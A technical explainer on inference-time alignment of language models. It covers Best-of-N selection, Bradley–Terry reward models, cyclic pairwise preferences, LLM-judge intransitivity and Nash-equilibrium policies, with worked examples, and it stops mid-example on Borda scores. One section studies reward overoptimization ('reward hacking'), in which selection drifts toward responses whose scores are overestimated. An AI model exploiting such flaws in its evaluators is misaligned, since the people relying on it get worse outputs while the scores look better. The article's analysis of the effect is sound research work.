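# Inference-time alignment of language models with general pairwise preferences

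## Background: aligning a model by choosing among its samples

Inference-time alignment improves a language model's responses without changing the model. It samples several responses to a prompt, evaluates them with a second tool, and returns one. In most published methods, the second tool is a reward model, which gives each response a single number. Newer work instead uses a tool that only estimates which of two responses people would prefer. These preferences can form cycles. When they do, no ranking fits them, and it is no longer obvious what "the best response" means or what guarantees are possible about finding it.

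### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt $x$ is the text a user gives the model, and a response $y$ is the complete text the model returns. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model that supplies the candidates. A rule that samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and then selects among the samples also has a random output, so it is also a policy and can be compared directly with the original model or a retrained one.

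Developers usually align a model by fine-tuning it, which adjusts its parameters to make preferred responses more probable. Fine-tuning takes a lot of computation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports using about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune a model of 6.7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning also requires access to the parameters, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) points out that companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that takes a prompt and returns text. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer that wants to adapt a third-party in-car assistant to its drivers' feedback. The manufacturer cannot change the model's weights and may not even see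 its output probabilities, but it can request ten answers to a prompt instead of one.

Choosing among samples avoids training the model, but it defers some of the work to inference. Training happens once, whereas drawing $N$ responses takes roughly $N$ times as much computation for every prompt. Someone also still has to collect preference data to build the tool used to evaluate the responses.

Selection can only re-weight responses that the model already produces. If a good response has probability 1 in 1,000 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, then 64 independent draws contain it about 6% of the time, and no selection rule helps in the other 94%. Hosseini and colleagues concede that fine-tuning remains necessary when the probability is negligible. Selection also needs varied candidates, but *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the candidates in many text-generation systems differ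 by only a word or two.

### Best-of-N

The standard method is Best-of-N:

1. Draw $N$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$.
2. Query the reward model for a score $\hat r(x, y_i)$ for each.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a news article, and the model gives one of three responses: a vague summary (70% of the time), an accurate one (28%), or a polished one that contains an invented detail (2%). The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $N = 4$, a typical set of samples is vague, accurate, vague, vague, and Best-of-N returns the accurate summary.

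The rule returns the polished summary if at least one of the four draws is polished, which has probability $1 - 0.98^4 \approx 8\%$. It returns the vague one only if all four are vague ($0.7^4 \approx 24\%$), and the accurate one in the remaining 68% of cases. The average score of the returned summary is 0.84, compared with 0.32 for a single sample.

Only the order of the rewards matters here, so multiplying every reward by ten would not change which sample is chosen. Sriraman and Block (2026) use this point in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* to argue against measuring a reward model's quality by its squared error.

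### Where the scores come from

Annotators rarely write down rewards. They look at two responses and pick one, and a statistical assumption turns those choices into numbers. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

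If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability of about 73%, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability of about 88%. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) compares this preference model to the Elo system in chess, which also gives each player one rating and predicts results from rating differences.

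To fit the rewards, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries and added a layer with a single number as its output. They then trained the whole network on human comparisons to minimize the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_{\text{win}}) - \hat r(x, y_{\text{lose}})\big),$$

where $y_{\text{win}}$ is the summary the annotator preferred. If the network already gives the winner a lead of 2, the penalty is 0.13. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the penalty is 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and past. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention.

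The resulting reward model is an estimate from noisy labels. In the same project, researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. The reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Sriraman and Block also note that if the data consist only of comparisons, it is unclear in what sense a "true" numerical reward exists for the model to approximate.

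### Reward overoptimization

Now suppose readers who check the summary against the article dislike the invented detail, so the polished summary is really worth −1 instead of 2. The other two scores are correct.

| $N$ | vague | accurate | polished, invented detail | average score | average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 24% | 68% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.60 |
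| 16 | 0.3% | 72% | 28% | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 1.73 | −0.45 |

The score rises with $N$ throughout the table. The true value peaks at about 0.65, around $N = 6$, and by $N = 64$ the user would be better off with a single unselected sample. Yet the reward model is exactly right on 98% of the responses $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces, and a check of fifty ordinary samples would be expected to turn up the bad response once.

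This is called reward overoptimization, or reward hacking. As selection gets stronger, it favours responses whose reward the reward model overestimates. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. They use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which stronger selection lowers the true reward.

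Random noise alone does not produce the fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the simplest case, in which the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. A response's expected true advantage is then its score advantage times

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

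With equal variances, a response that scores 4 above average has a true reward only 2 above average, on average, but more selection still helps. The true reward can decline only if the errors are distributed differently, for example with large overestimates on a few rare responses, as in the table.

The decline does occur in practice. Because human labels are costly, Gao and colleagues let a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters stand in for people, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and measured the gold score as they selected harder with the smaller ones. They expressed the strength of selection as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. For Best-of-N without ties it equals $\log N - (N-1)/N$, about 3.2 at $N = 64$. With $d$ for its square root, the gold reward followed

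$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

which rises, peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and then falls. They chose this form from data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then tested it at up to $N = 60{,}000$, where it held. The gold standard was another model, so the experiment shows what happens when one network imitates another imperfectly. The gap between a network and people could have a different shape.

More recent measurements use less ambiguous outcomes. Schweisthal and colleagues ran Best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, using three reference models and 512 stored responses per problem. With one of their two reward models as the scorer, the selected response's score kept rising with $N$ while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score does not indicate when to stop increasing $N$. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action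 Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in robot controllers, where larger $N$ increasingly favours candidate actions with over-optimistic scores.

Collecting more comparisons helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the allowed KL divergence. In this model, selecting harder brings no further gain once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. The paper's experiments raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and, at each $M$, used best-of-$N$ selection with $N$ up to 8,192. The peak gain tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely, though for the smallest reward model $\log M$ fitted about as well. Over that 500-fold increase in data, $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only 40%.

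Several remedies soften the selection. Khalaf and colleagues study drawing a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$ instead of always taking the top one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) builds pessimism into the selection without retraining the reward model. In the robot experiments, soft selection gave only a modest improvement.

Hosseini and colleagues give overoptimization as one reason to abandon scalar rewards, arguing that a single number condenses preference information too much. But using general preferences does not by itself remove the problem. The failure in the table comes from an error about a rare response, and a tool that compares pairs can make the same kind of error because it is also an estimate. If it wrongly rates the polished summary as better than each of the other two, any rule that relies on it will return that summary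 whenever it is sampled, and the percentages in the table will stay the same.

### Samples and queries

Any claim about what such methods can achieve must specify the information they can use. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines a sample-and-evaluate framework, in which the algorithm can only draw $N$ responses from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and, for each response $y_i$, observe the reward $\hat r(x, y_i)$ and the probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$. The framework uses $N$ as its measure of computation, regardless of architecture or hardware. Sriraman and Block use a version without the probabilities, which suits commercial interfaces that return only text.

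With a comparator, the algorithm samples responses as before but queries them in pairs. For each pair it receives $\hat P(y_i \succ y_j \mid x)$, an estimate of the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second. The comparator may be a network trained on preference data or a general language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. Since the two directions of a comparison sum to one, each pair needs only one query, and $N$ responses have $N(N-1)/2$ pairs. For $N = 64$, that is 2,016 comparisons, whereas a reward model would need 64 scores. A knockout tournament would need only 63 comparisons, but if preferences are cyclic, its winner depends on the draw. Hosseini and colleagues query every pair and leave schemes that need fewer comparisons to future work.

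### From scores to comparisons

Machine translation systems chose among candidate outputs by reranking them long before language model alignment became a topic. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used Best-of-N to compare scoring methods. They found that quality peaked at a smaller N, and at a lower level, when they selected samples by ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, than when they used a learned reward.

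The move away from scores began in fine-tuning. In work first released in December 2023, Munos and colleagues replaced the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses as input. They trained the language model towards a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. A series of later fine-tuning algorithms had the same target.

Theory about selection at sampling time relied on a reward score for longer. Huang and colleagues measured success by the expected value of a true numerical reward. In March 2026, Sriraman and Block instead measured how often the selected response beats one from the reference policy, but an underlying reward still determined every comparison, so preferences could not form cycles. Hosseini and colleagues dropped that assumption in September 2026. They describe their work as initiating the study of black-box inference-time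 alignment under general preferences, which is fair as a claim about the Nash target and the guarantees, but pairwise selection itself was not new. PairRM, one of the two comparators in their experiments, comes from a 2023 paper by Jiang, Ren and Lin on combining the outputs of several language models through pairwise ranking.

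## What pairwise preferences can express that a score cannot

Once Hosseini and colleagues drop the underlying reward, very little structure remains. They call the source of the pairwise probabilities a preference oracle, and the only requirement on it is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) + P(y' \succ y \mid x) = 1.$$

General preferences only need to satisfy $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$, where $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$. If 80% of people prefer $y$, the other 20% prefer $y'$, and a response compared with a copy of itself gets exactly one half. The equation doesn't constrain how different pairs relate to each other. Even if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A can beat C with any probability from 0 to 1.

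A reward model is far more restrictive than general preferences, which allow a separate probability for each of the 2,016 pairs among 64 responses. The Bradley–Terry model derives all of these probabilities from 64 rewards, only 63 of which are free because the zero point is arbitrary. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou et al., 2024) treats Bradley–Terry as a special case of general preferences.

### What Bradley–Terry adds

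The Bradley–Terry model ties pairs together through their odds, meaning the probability for divided by the probability against. The odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$ equal $e^{r(y)}/e^{r(y')}$, so when two comparisons share response B, its reward cancels:

$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}.$$

If 80% of people prefer A to B, the odds of A over B are 4. If 70% prefer B to C, the odds of B over C are 7/3. These two comparisons determine the odds of A over C, which must be 4 × 7/3 = 28/3, a probability of about 90%.

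When both odds on the right exceed one, their product exceeds each of them. Bradley–Terry preferences are therefore transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then most must prefer A to C, and by a larger majority than in either of the other two comparisons.

### A cycle of three responses

Now suppose someone does run the third comparison, and 60% of people prefer C to A. Each entry below is the probability that people prefer the row's response to the column's.

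| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

These are valid general preferences because opposite entries sum to one, but they do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. That model requires the product of the odds around the cycle to be 1, and here it is $4 \times 7/3 \times 3/2 = 14$.

Replacing the logistic function with some other increasing function would not help. Any score that gives the majority's choice the higher number in every pair needs $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles are the only obstacle of this kind: if majority preferences contain no cycle, some score orders every pair as the majority does. (That score may still get the percentages wrong.)

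Training a reward model on these preferences produces a ranking anyway. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.41 and gives B and C a reward of 0. It predicts that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and B and C tie. Best-of-N with this reward model returns A whenever A is in the sample, although 60% of people prefer C to A. More annotations would not fix this, because this is already the best fit with unlimited data.

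The ranking also depends on which pairs the annotators see. Suppose the reference policy produces A and C 45% of the time each and B 10% of the time, and annotators compare independent draws from it. The fitted rewards become 0.28 for C, 0.12 for A and 0 for B, so C now ranks first even though no one's preferences have changed. Munos and colleagues make the more general point that even with unlimited data, a learned reward depends on the policy that generated the comparisons, whereas a preference model essentially does not, because it estimates each pair separately. They also describe a population of three nearly equal groups in which an arbitrarily small change in group sizes changes which response ranks first.

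### Where cycles come from

A group can have cyclic preferences when none of its members do. Take three groups of equal size:

- the first ranks A over B over C
- the second ranks B over C over A
- the third ranks C over A over B

A two-thirds majority prefers A to B (the first and third groups), B to C (the first and second), and C to A (the second and third). This is Condorcet's voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation behind it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

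Aggregation can only produce cycles up to a certain strength, though. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". In a population of consistent people, the three probabilities therefore sum to at most 2, and adding Bradley–Terry noise to each person's choices does not raise this ceiling. In the table above they sum to 2.1. At least 10% of that population must have circular preferences of their own, and the following mix gives exactly the numbers in the table:

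| Share of people | Preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | A over B over C |
| 30% | C over A over B |
| 20% | B over C over A |
| 10% | A over B, B over C, and C over A |

An individual can have the cyclic preferences in the last row for the same reason a group can. Suppose someone judges answers on clarity, depth and tone, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. If the three criteria rank the answers as the three equal groups did, that person's preferences will form a cycle. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals really have non-transitive preferences.

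Two groups can be enough to produce a cycle, even when each follows its own Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 40% of people prefer A to B and B to C, each with odds of 9 to 1, and the other 60% have the reverse ranking, with odds of 3 to 1 at each step. The share choosing A over B is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 51\%$, and the share choosing B over C is the same. For A against C, the odds are 81 to 1 in the smaller group and 9 to 1 the other way in the larger, so the share choosing A is $0.4 \times 0.988 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \approx 45.5\%$. The smaller group wins the first two comparisons because its preferences are stronger. Both groups have strong preferences between A and C, so the larger one wins.

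A mixture can also be transitive without fitting Bradley–Terry. If half the population follows the 9-to-1 pattern and the other half chooses at random, 70% choose A over B, 70% choose B over C and 74% choose A over C. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rates would imply 84% for the last pair. Best-of-N would still rank these three responses correctly, so this kind of misfit matters much less for selection than a cycle does.

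Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They assume that each annotator's ranking is drawn at random from a particular family of distributions. In the simplest member of that family, all rankings are equally likely, so annotators agree only by chance. A cycle anywhere counts, even among responses that no sensible rule would return. Under similar assumptions, they show that a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other one, becomes increasingly rare. Yet in experiments by Hosseini and colleagues, the response with the best average result was a Condorcet winner in 73.8% of samples of 64. Real responses evidently differ in quality in ways that the random-ranking model leaves out.

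### Using comparisons when a score exists

A method can use comparisons without being able to represent general preferences. An ordinary reward model learns from comparisons, but it outputs one number per response, so the preferences it implies are transitive even if the annotators' preferences were not.

A developer may also prefer a comparator even when a true score exists. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies the case where every response is either good or bad, so the true reward is 1 or 0. For each prompt, the training data contain $k$ sampled responses, each labeled good or bad. The procedure learns a comparator from pairs containing one good and one bad response. For a new prompt, it draws $k$ responses, compares every pair, and returns the response with the most wins.

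Suppose the sample contains $B$ bad responses and at least one good one, and the comparator is right on every good–bad pair. Each good response then wins at least $B$ comparisons. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it wins at most $B - 1$. The response with the most wins in this tournament is therefore good, even if the comparator's answers on good–good and bad–bad pairs are arbitrary, including cycles. If each draw has a 10% chance of being good and the developer tolerates a 5% failure rate, then by the theorem 37 responses per prompt are enough, given enough training data.

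Learning the 0-or-1 reward first can fail where the tournament succeeds. One construction by Hanneke and colleagues amounts to ordering answers from cautious to bold, with every answer beyond some cutoff unacceptable. The cutoff varies unpredictably between prompts, and the reference policy produces only the two answers on either side of it. A learned 0-or-1 reward cannot locate the cutoff on a new prompt, but a comparator can pick the better answer using only the rule that the more cautious answer is never worse. A real-valued score for caution would also solve this example, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning real-valued rewards would be enough in general.

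So their result concerns what is easy to learn. In their setting, a comparator that cycles between good and bad responses has made a mistake that better training could remove, whereas an error-free comparator would return the cycle among A, B and C in the earlier table. If pairwise selection outperforms a reward model in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that comparison is easier to learn, even if a score could represent every true preference involved.

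### Comparators and the order of the responses

A language model prompted to compare two answers replies with a choice. To get a probability, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, take the model's probabilities for the two possible reply tokens and rescale them to sum to one. Hosseini and colleagues instead use networks trained to compare answers, PairRM (0.4 billion parameters) and LLaMA3-PM (8 billion).

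A language model reads the two answers one after the other, and its choice often depends on which comes first. Let $q(y, y')$ be the probability that the judge picks $y$ when $y$ comes first. Suppose $q(y, y') = 0.9$ and $q(y', y) = 0.6$. Read as preferences, these sum to 1.5, which violates the one constraint on general preferences. The usual repair is to ask in both orders and average:

$$\hat P(y \succ y') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,q(y, y') + 1 - q(y', y)\,\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,0.9 + 0.4\,] = 0.65.$$

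The reverse preference comes out at 0.35, and the two always sum to one. The price is twice as many queries.

Hosseini and colleagues' algorithms query each pair once and set the reverse entry to $1 - \hat P$. This satisfies the constraint too, but unless the comparator already corrects for order internally, the bias stays in the matrix. In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer and the algorithm always shows the earlier sample first. The first sample then beats everything, the second beats everything except the first, and so on. The matrix is perfectly transitive and contains no information about quality. (For the separate language-model judge that grades their final outputs, Hosseini and colleagues do ask in both orders, and count a win only if the two verdicts agree.)

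With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found 17–44% fewer non-transitive cases when they averaged its preferences over both orders of the two responses than when they chose the order at random. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, averaging slightly increased the number of non-transitive cases. Its preferences depended so heavily on order that many averages were close to one half, where small fluctuations determine which response is preferred.

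### How often judges go in circles

The standard unit of measurement is the circular triad, a set of three responses whose pairwise results form a cycle. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give a formula that needs only the number of wins $s_i$ of each of the $n$ responses:

$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{s_i}{2}.$$

A transitive triple of responses contains exactly one response that beats the other two, and a circular triple contains none. We can therefore find the number of circular triples, $T$, by counting the triples that contain such a response and subtracting that count from the total number of triples. The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of $T$ to its largest possible value, so it equals 1 for a perfectly transitive judge.

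The table gives the measured rates of preference cycles among individual triples of answers to the same prompt. If a coin flip decided each of the three comparisons, a cycle would occur a quarter of the time. The Xu figures cover four sets of three models on an instruction-following benchmark. The others come from *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026), which tested judges on long answers to questions.

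| Judge | Non-transitive triples | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama-4-Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments are close to random, with more than 96% of its triples including at least one comparison whose result changed with the order of the responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) likewise reports less intransitivity for GPT-4o than for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and a rate of only 2% in one set of GPT-4o labels. In that study, writing out reasoning before the verdict made pairwise judgments more accurate but also more intransitive, and Xu and colleagues also saw more cycles with it. All of these judges are well behind the current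 frontier, so today's best judges may well produce fewer cycles.

A low cycle rate is weak evidence of a good judge. The three judges in Jahan and colleagues' study agreed with human choices about equally often, 68–69% of the time, although their cycle rates differ by a factor of three. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a judge that drew a random ranking on every run would never produce a cycle.

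For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate of circular triads was highest among three models of similar strength and lowest in sets that included a clearly weaker model. This is unfavourable for inference-time alignment, where all the candidates come from one model and are often close in quality. At a rate of 5%, a sample of 64 responses would contain about 2,000 circular triads. Averaging over many prompts hides these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over the whole benchmark, they found no cycle among 20 models.

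### Disagreement or error

Comparable figures for people are harder to find. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but tested only the model judges for transitivity. Single human choices are also too noisy to reveal much about whether a person's preferences are transitive. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. People who pick the answer they truly favour 80% of the time would repeat their choice exactly that often ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$). At this error rate, someone with a perfectly consistent ranking would still produce a cycle in 16% of triples, more than any judge in the table except GPT-3.5-Turbo.

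Repeated measurements can separate a stable cycle from this kind of noise. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items on each of four tasks, many times per pair and in both orders. They tested the stronger property from the Bradley–Terry section: if a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should prefer A to C at least as strongly as it prefers A to B or B to C. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations exceeded what random noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the prompt wording and order fixed. In one example about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

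Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model is mixing several consistent rankings, as a divided population would. Their mixture of Bradley–Terry models usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, though they concede that correlated noise could produce the same pattern and that they have no evidence for the inferred rankings beyond the fit itself. Human answers to the same moral dilemmas also split into three rankings. One that protects children and pregnant women received 59% of the mixture weight, one that protects doctors and executives received 26%, and a third received 15%. This split is direct evidence of the kind of disagreement that can produce a majority cycle, although a divided population need not have one.

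But stable inconsistencies also appeared in the two of the four tasks that had correct answers. One of these compared US cities by population, which provides a true score. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities in two of its inferred rankings and forty-first in the dominant one, and 13.8% of triples involving Denver violated the tested property, against 5.7% overall. A comparator can therefore have cyclic preferences that persist in both presentation orders and under every prompt wording, even when a true ranking exists.

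The opposite error is also possible. Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas fit a single ranking, which resembled the ranking that carried 59% of the weight in the human data. A model like this would look consistent as a preference oracle because it leaves out the preferences that make up the other 41%.

Showing that a cycle exists in $P^*$ and not just in $\hat P$ would require asking many people to compare the same three responses. Distinguishing a 60% majority from a tie takes roughly 100 people per pair. This is feasible for one triple, but covering all the pairs in a single sample of 64 responses would take about 200,000 judgments.

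## The Nash equilibrium as the target

When preferences form a cycle, every response in it loses to another. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, 60% of people prefer C to A, 80% prefer A to B, and 70% prefer B to C. If a rule always returns the same response, A is the safest choice, because at least 40% of people prefer it to either alternative. But a majority still prefers C to A, so it is hard to call A the best response.

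Mixing responses improves on this. A policy that returns A half the time and C half the time wins 55% of comparisons with A, 55% with B and 45% with C, so its lowest win rate is 45% instead of 40%. A Nash policy is a mixture whose lowest win rate is as high as possible.

### The preference game

Munos and colleagues extend preferences from responses to policies by averaging:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

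The win rate of $\pi$ against another policy is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response drawn from $\pi$ to one drawn from the other policy. This defines a game in which two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. The first player chooses $\pi$ and receives its win rate as the payoff, and the second player receives one minus that. Subtracting one half from both payoffs makes the game zero-sum, and it is symmetric because both players have the same options. The game is hypothetical, and the second player is included to work out how badly a policy could do.

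Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that, with finitely many responses, a player loses nothing by having to reveal a policy first:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi') = \min_{\pi'} \max_{\pi} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

(A limit on response length makes the number of responses finite.) Let $v$ be the left side. Since $P(\pi \succ \pi') = 1 - P(\pi' \succ \pi)$, the right side equals $1 - \max_{\pi'} \min_{\pi} P(\pi' \succ \pi)$. The subtracted term is the left side with $\pi$ and $\pi'$ swapped, so it also equals $v$. Therefore $v = 1 - v$, and $v = 1/2$.

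A Nash policy $\pi^*$ is any policy that attains the maximum on the left, so

$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

If both players use a policy that wins at least half the time against every policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because the opponent can choose the same policy, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself.

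The guarantee is an average over people and random draws, so it does not extend to any particular user. It is also relative, and the Nash policy will return poor responses if every available response is poor.

### Solving the three-response cycle

Let the Nash policy put weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ on A, B and C. No response can win more than half the time against it, and these win rates, weighted by $a$, $b$ and $c$, average exactly one half. So every response with positive weight must win exactly half the time. Writing each preference as its excess over one half (0.3 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C, 0.1 for C over A), the conditions for A and B are

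$$0.3\,b - 0.1\,c = 0, \qquad -0.3\,a + 0.2\,c = 0.$$

So $c = 3b$ and $c = 1.5a$. Since the weights sum to one, $a = 1/3$, $b = 1/6$ and $c = 1/2$. The check is short:

| Challenger | Win rate against the Nash policy |
|---|---|
| A | 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.5 |
| B | 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.7 = 0.5 |
| C | 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.3 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Testing single responses is enough, because a policy's win rate is an average over the responses it returns.

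In a three-way cycle, each response's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the most weight because only B beats it, and B loses so heavily to A that it is rarely worth returning. Only the relative sizes of the margins matter, so majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% would leave the weights unchanged.

These weights do not measure popularity. In the population that produced this cycle, 40% of people ranked A first, 30% C and 20% B, yet C gets half the weight. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a smooth, learnable transformation of the pairwise preferences as the payoff cannot, in general, make the equilibrium reproduce a chosen target distribution, even when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

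Each response in the table ties with the Nash policy, so any mixture of them does too. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ returns only these three responses, the Nash policy beats it exactly half the time, whatever their frequencies. It would win more often if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ also produced responses that lose to all three, as a real model usually does. But the Nash policy maximizes its worst-case win rate, and anyone who mainly wants to beat $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can do better with another rule.

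### When one response beats all the others

If there is a Condorcet winner W, the deterministic policy that always returns W wins at least half the time against any policy, so it is a Nash policy. It is the only one, because it wins more than half the time against any policy that sometimes returns something else.

If no single response beats all the others, but every response in some group beats every response outside it, the equilibrium gives weight only to responses in that group. Shi and colleagues credit earlier work with proving this for the standard game, assuming no exact ties. Social choice theorists call the smallest such group the Smith set. If A, B and C form this set, a fourth response that loses to all three gets no weight, however often $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces it.

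Finding a Condorcet winner doesn't require accurate percentages. Shi and colleagues replace each preference $P$ in the game with a transformed value $\Psi(P)$. They show that the Condorcet winner remains the unique solution exactly when $\Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t < 1/2$ and $\Psi(t) \geq \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t > 1/2$. A comparator can therefore overstate or understate majorities and still lead to the right response, provided it gets the direction of each majority right. In a cycle, however, the percentages matter. If a comparator reported only the winner of each pair in the running example, the computed weights would be one third each, and A would beat that mixture about 57% of the time.

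The Nash policy can also change abruptly. Suppose the share preferring C to A falls gradually from 60%. As it approaches 50%, the weight on A rises from 33% towards 40%. Just below 50%, A becomes a Condorcet winner and its weight jumps to 100%. Munos and colleagues present smoothness as an advantage of the Nash policy. In their example of three nearly equal groups, a tiny change in group sizes reverses the fitted reward ranking, but the Nash weights move no further than the group sizes do. This bound holds while the preferences form a cycle but fails when the cycle breaks.

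### Selecting by Borda score

A simpler rule returns the response with the highest Borda score, which is the response's average probability of winning a comparison. If the three responses are weighted equally and each is counted as tying with itself, A scores 0.57 and B and C each score 0.47, so the rule picks A.

The score depends on what the opponents are. Suppose the reference policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8:

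| Response | Borda score against $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ |
|---|---|
| A | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.45 |
| B | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| C | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.49 |

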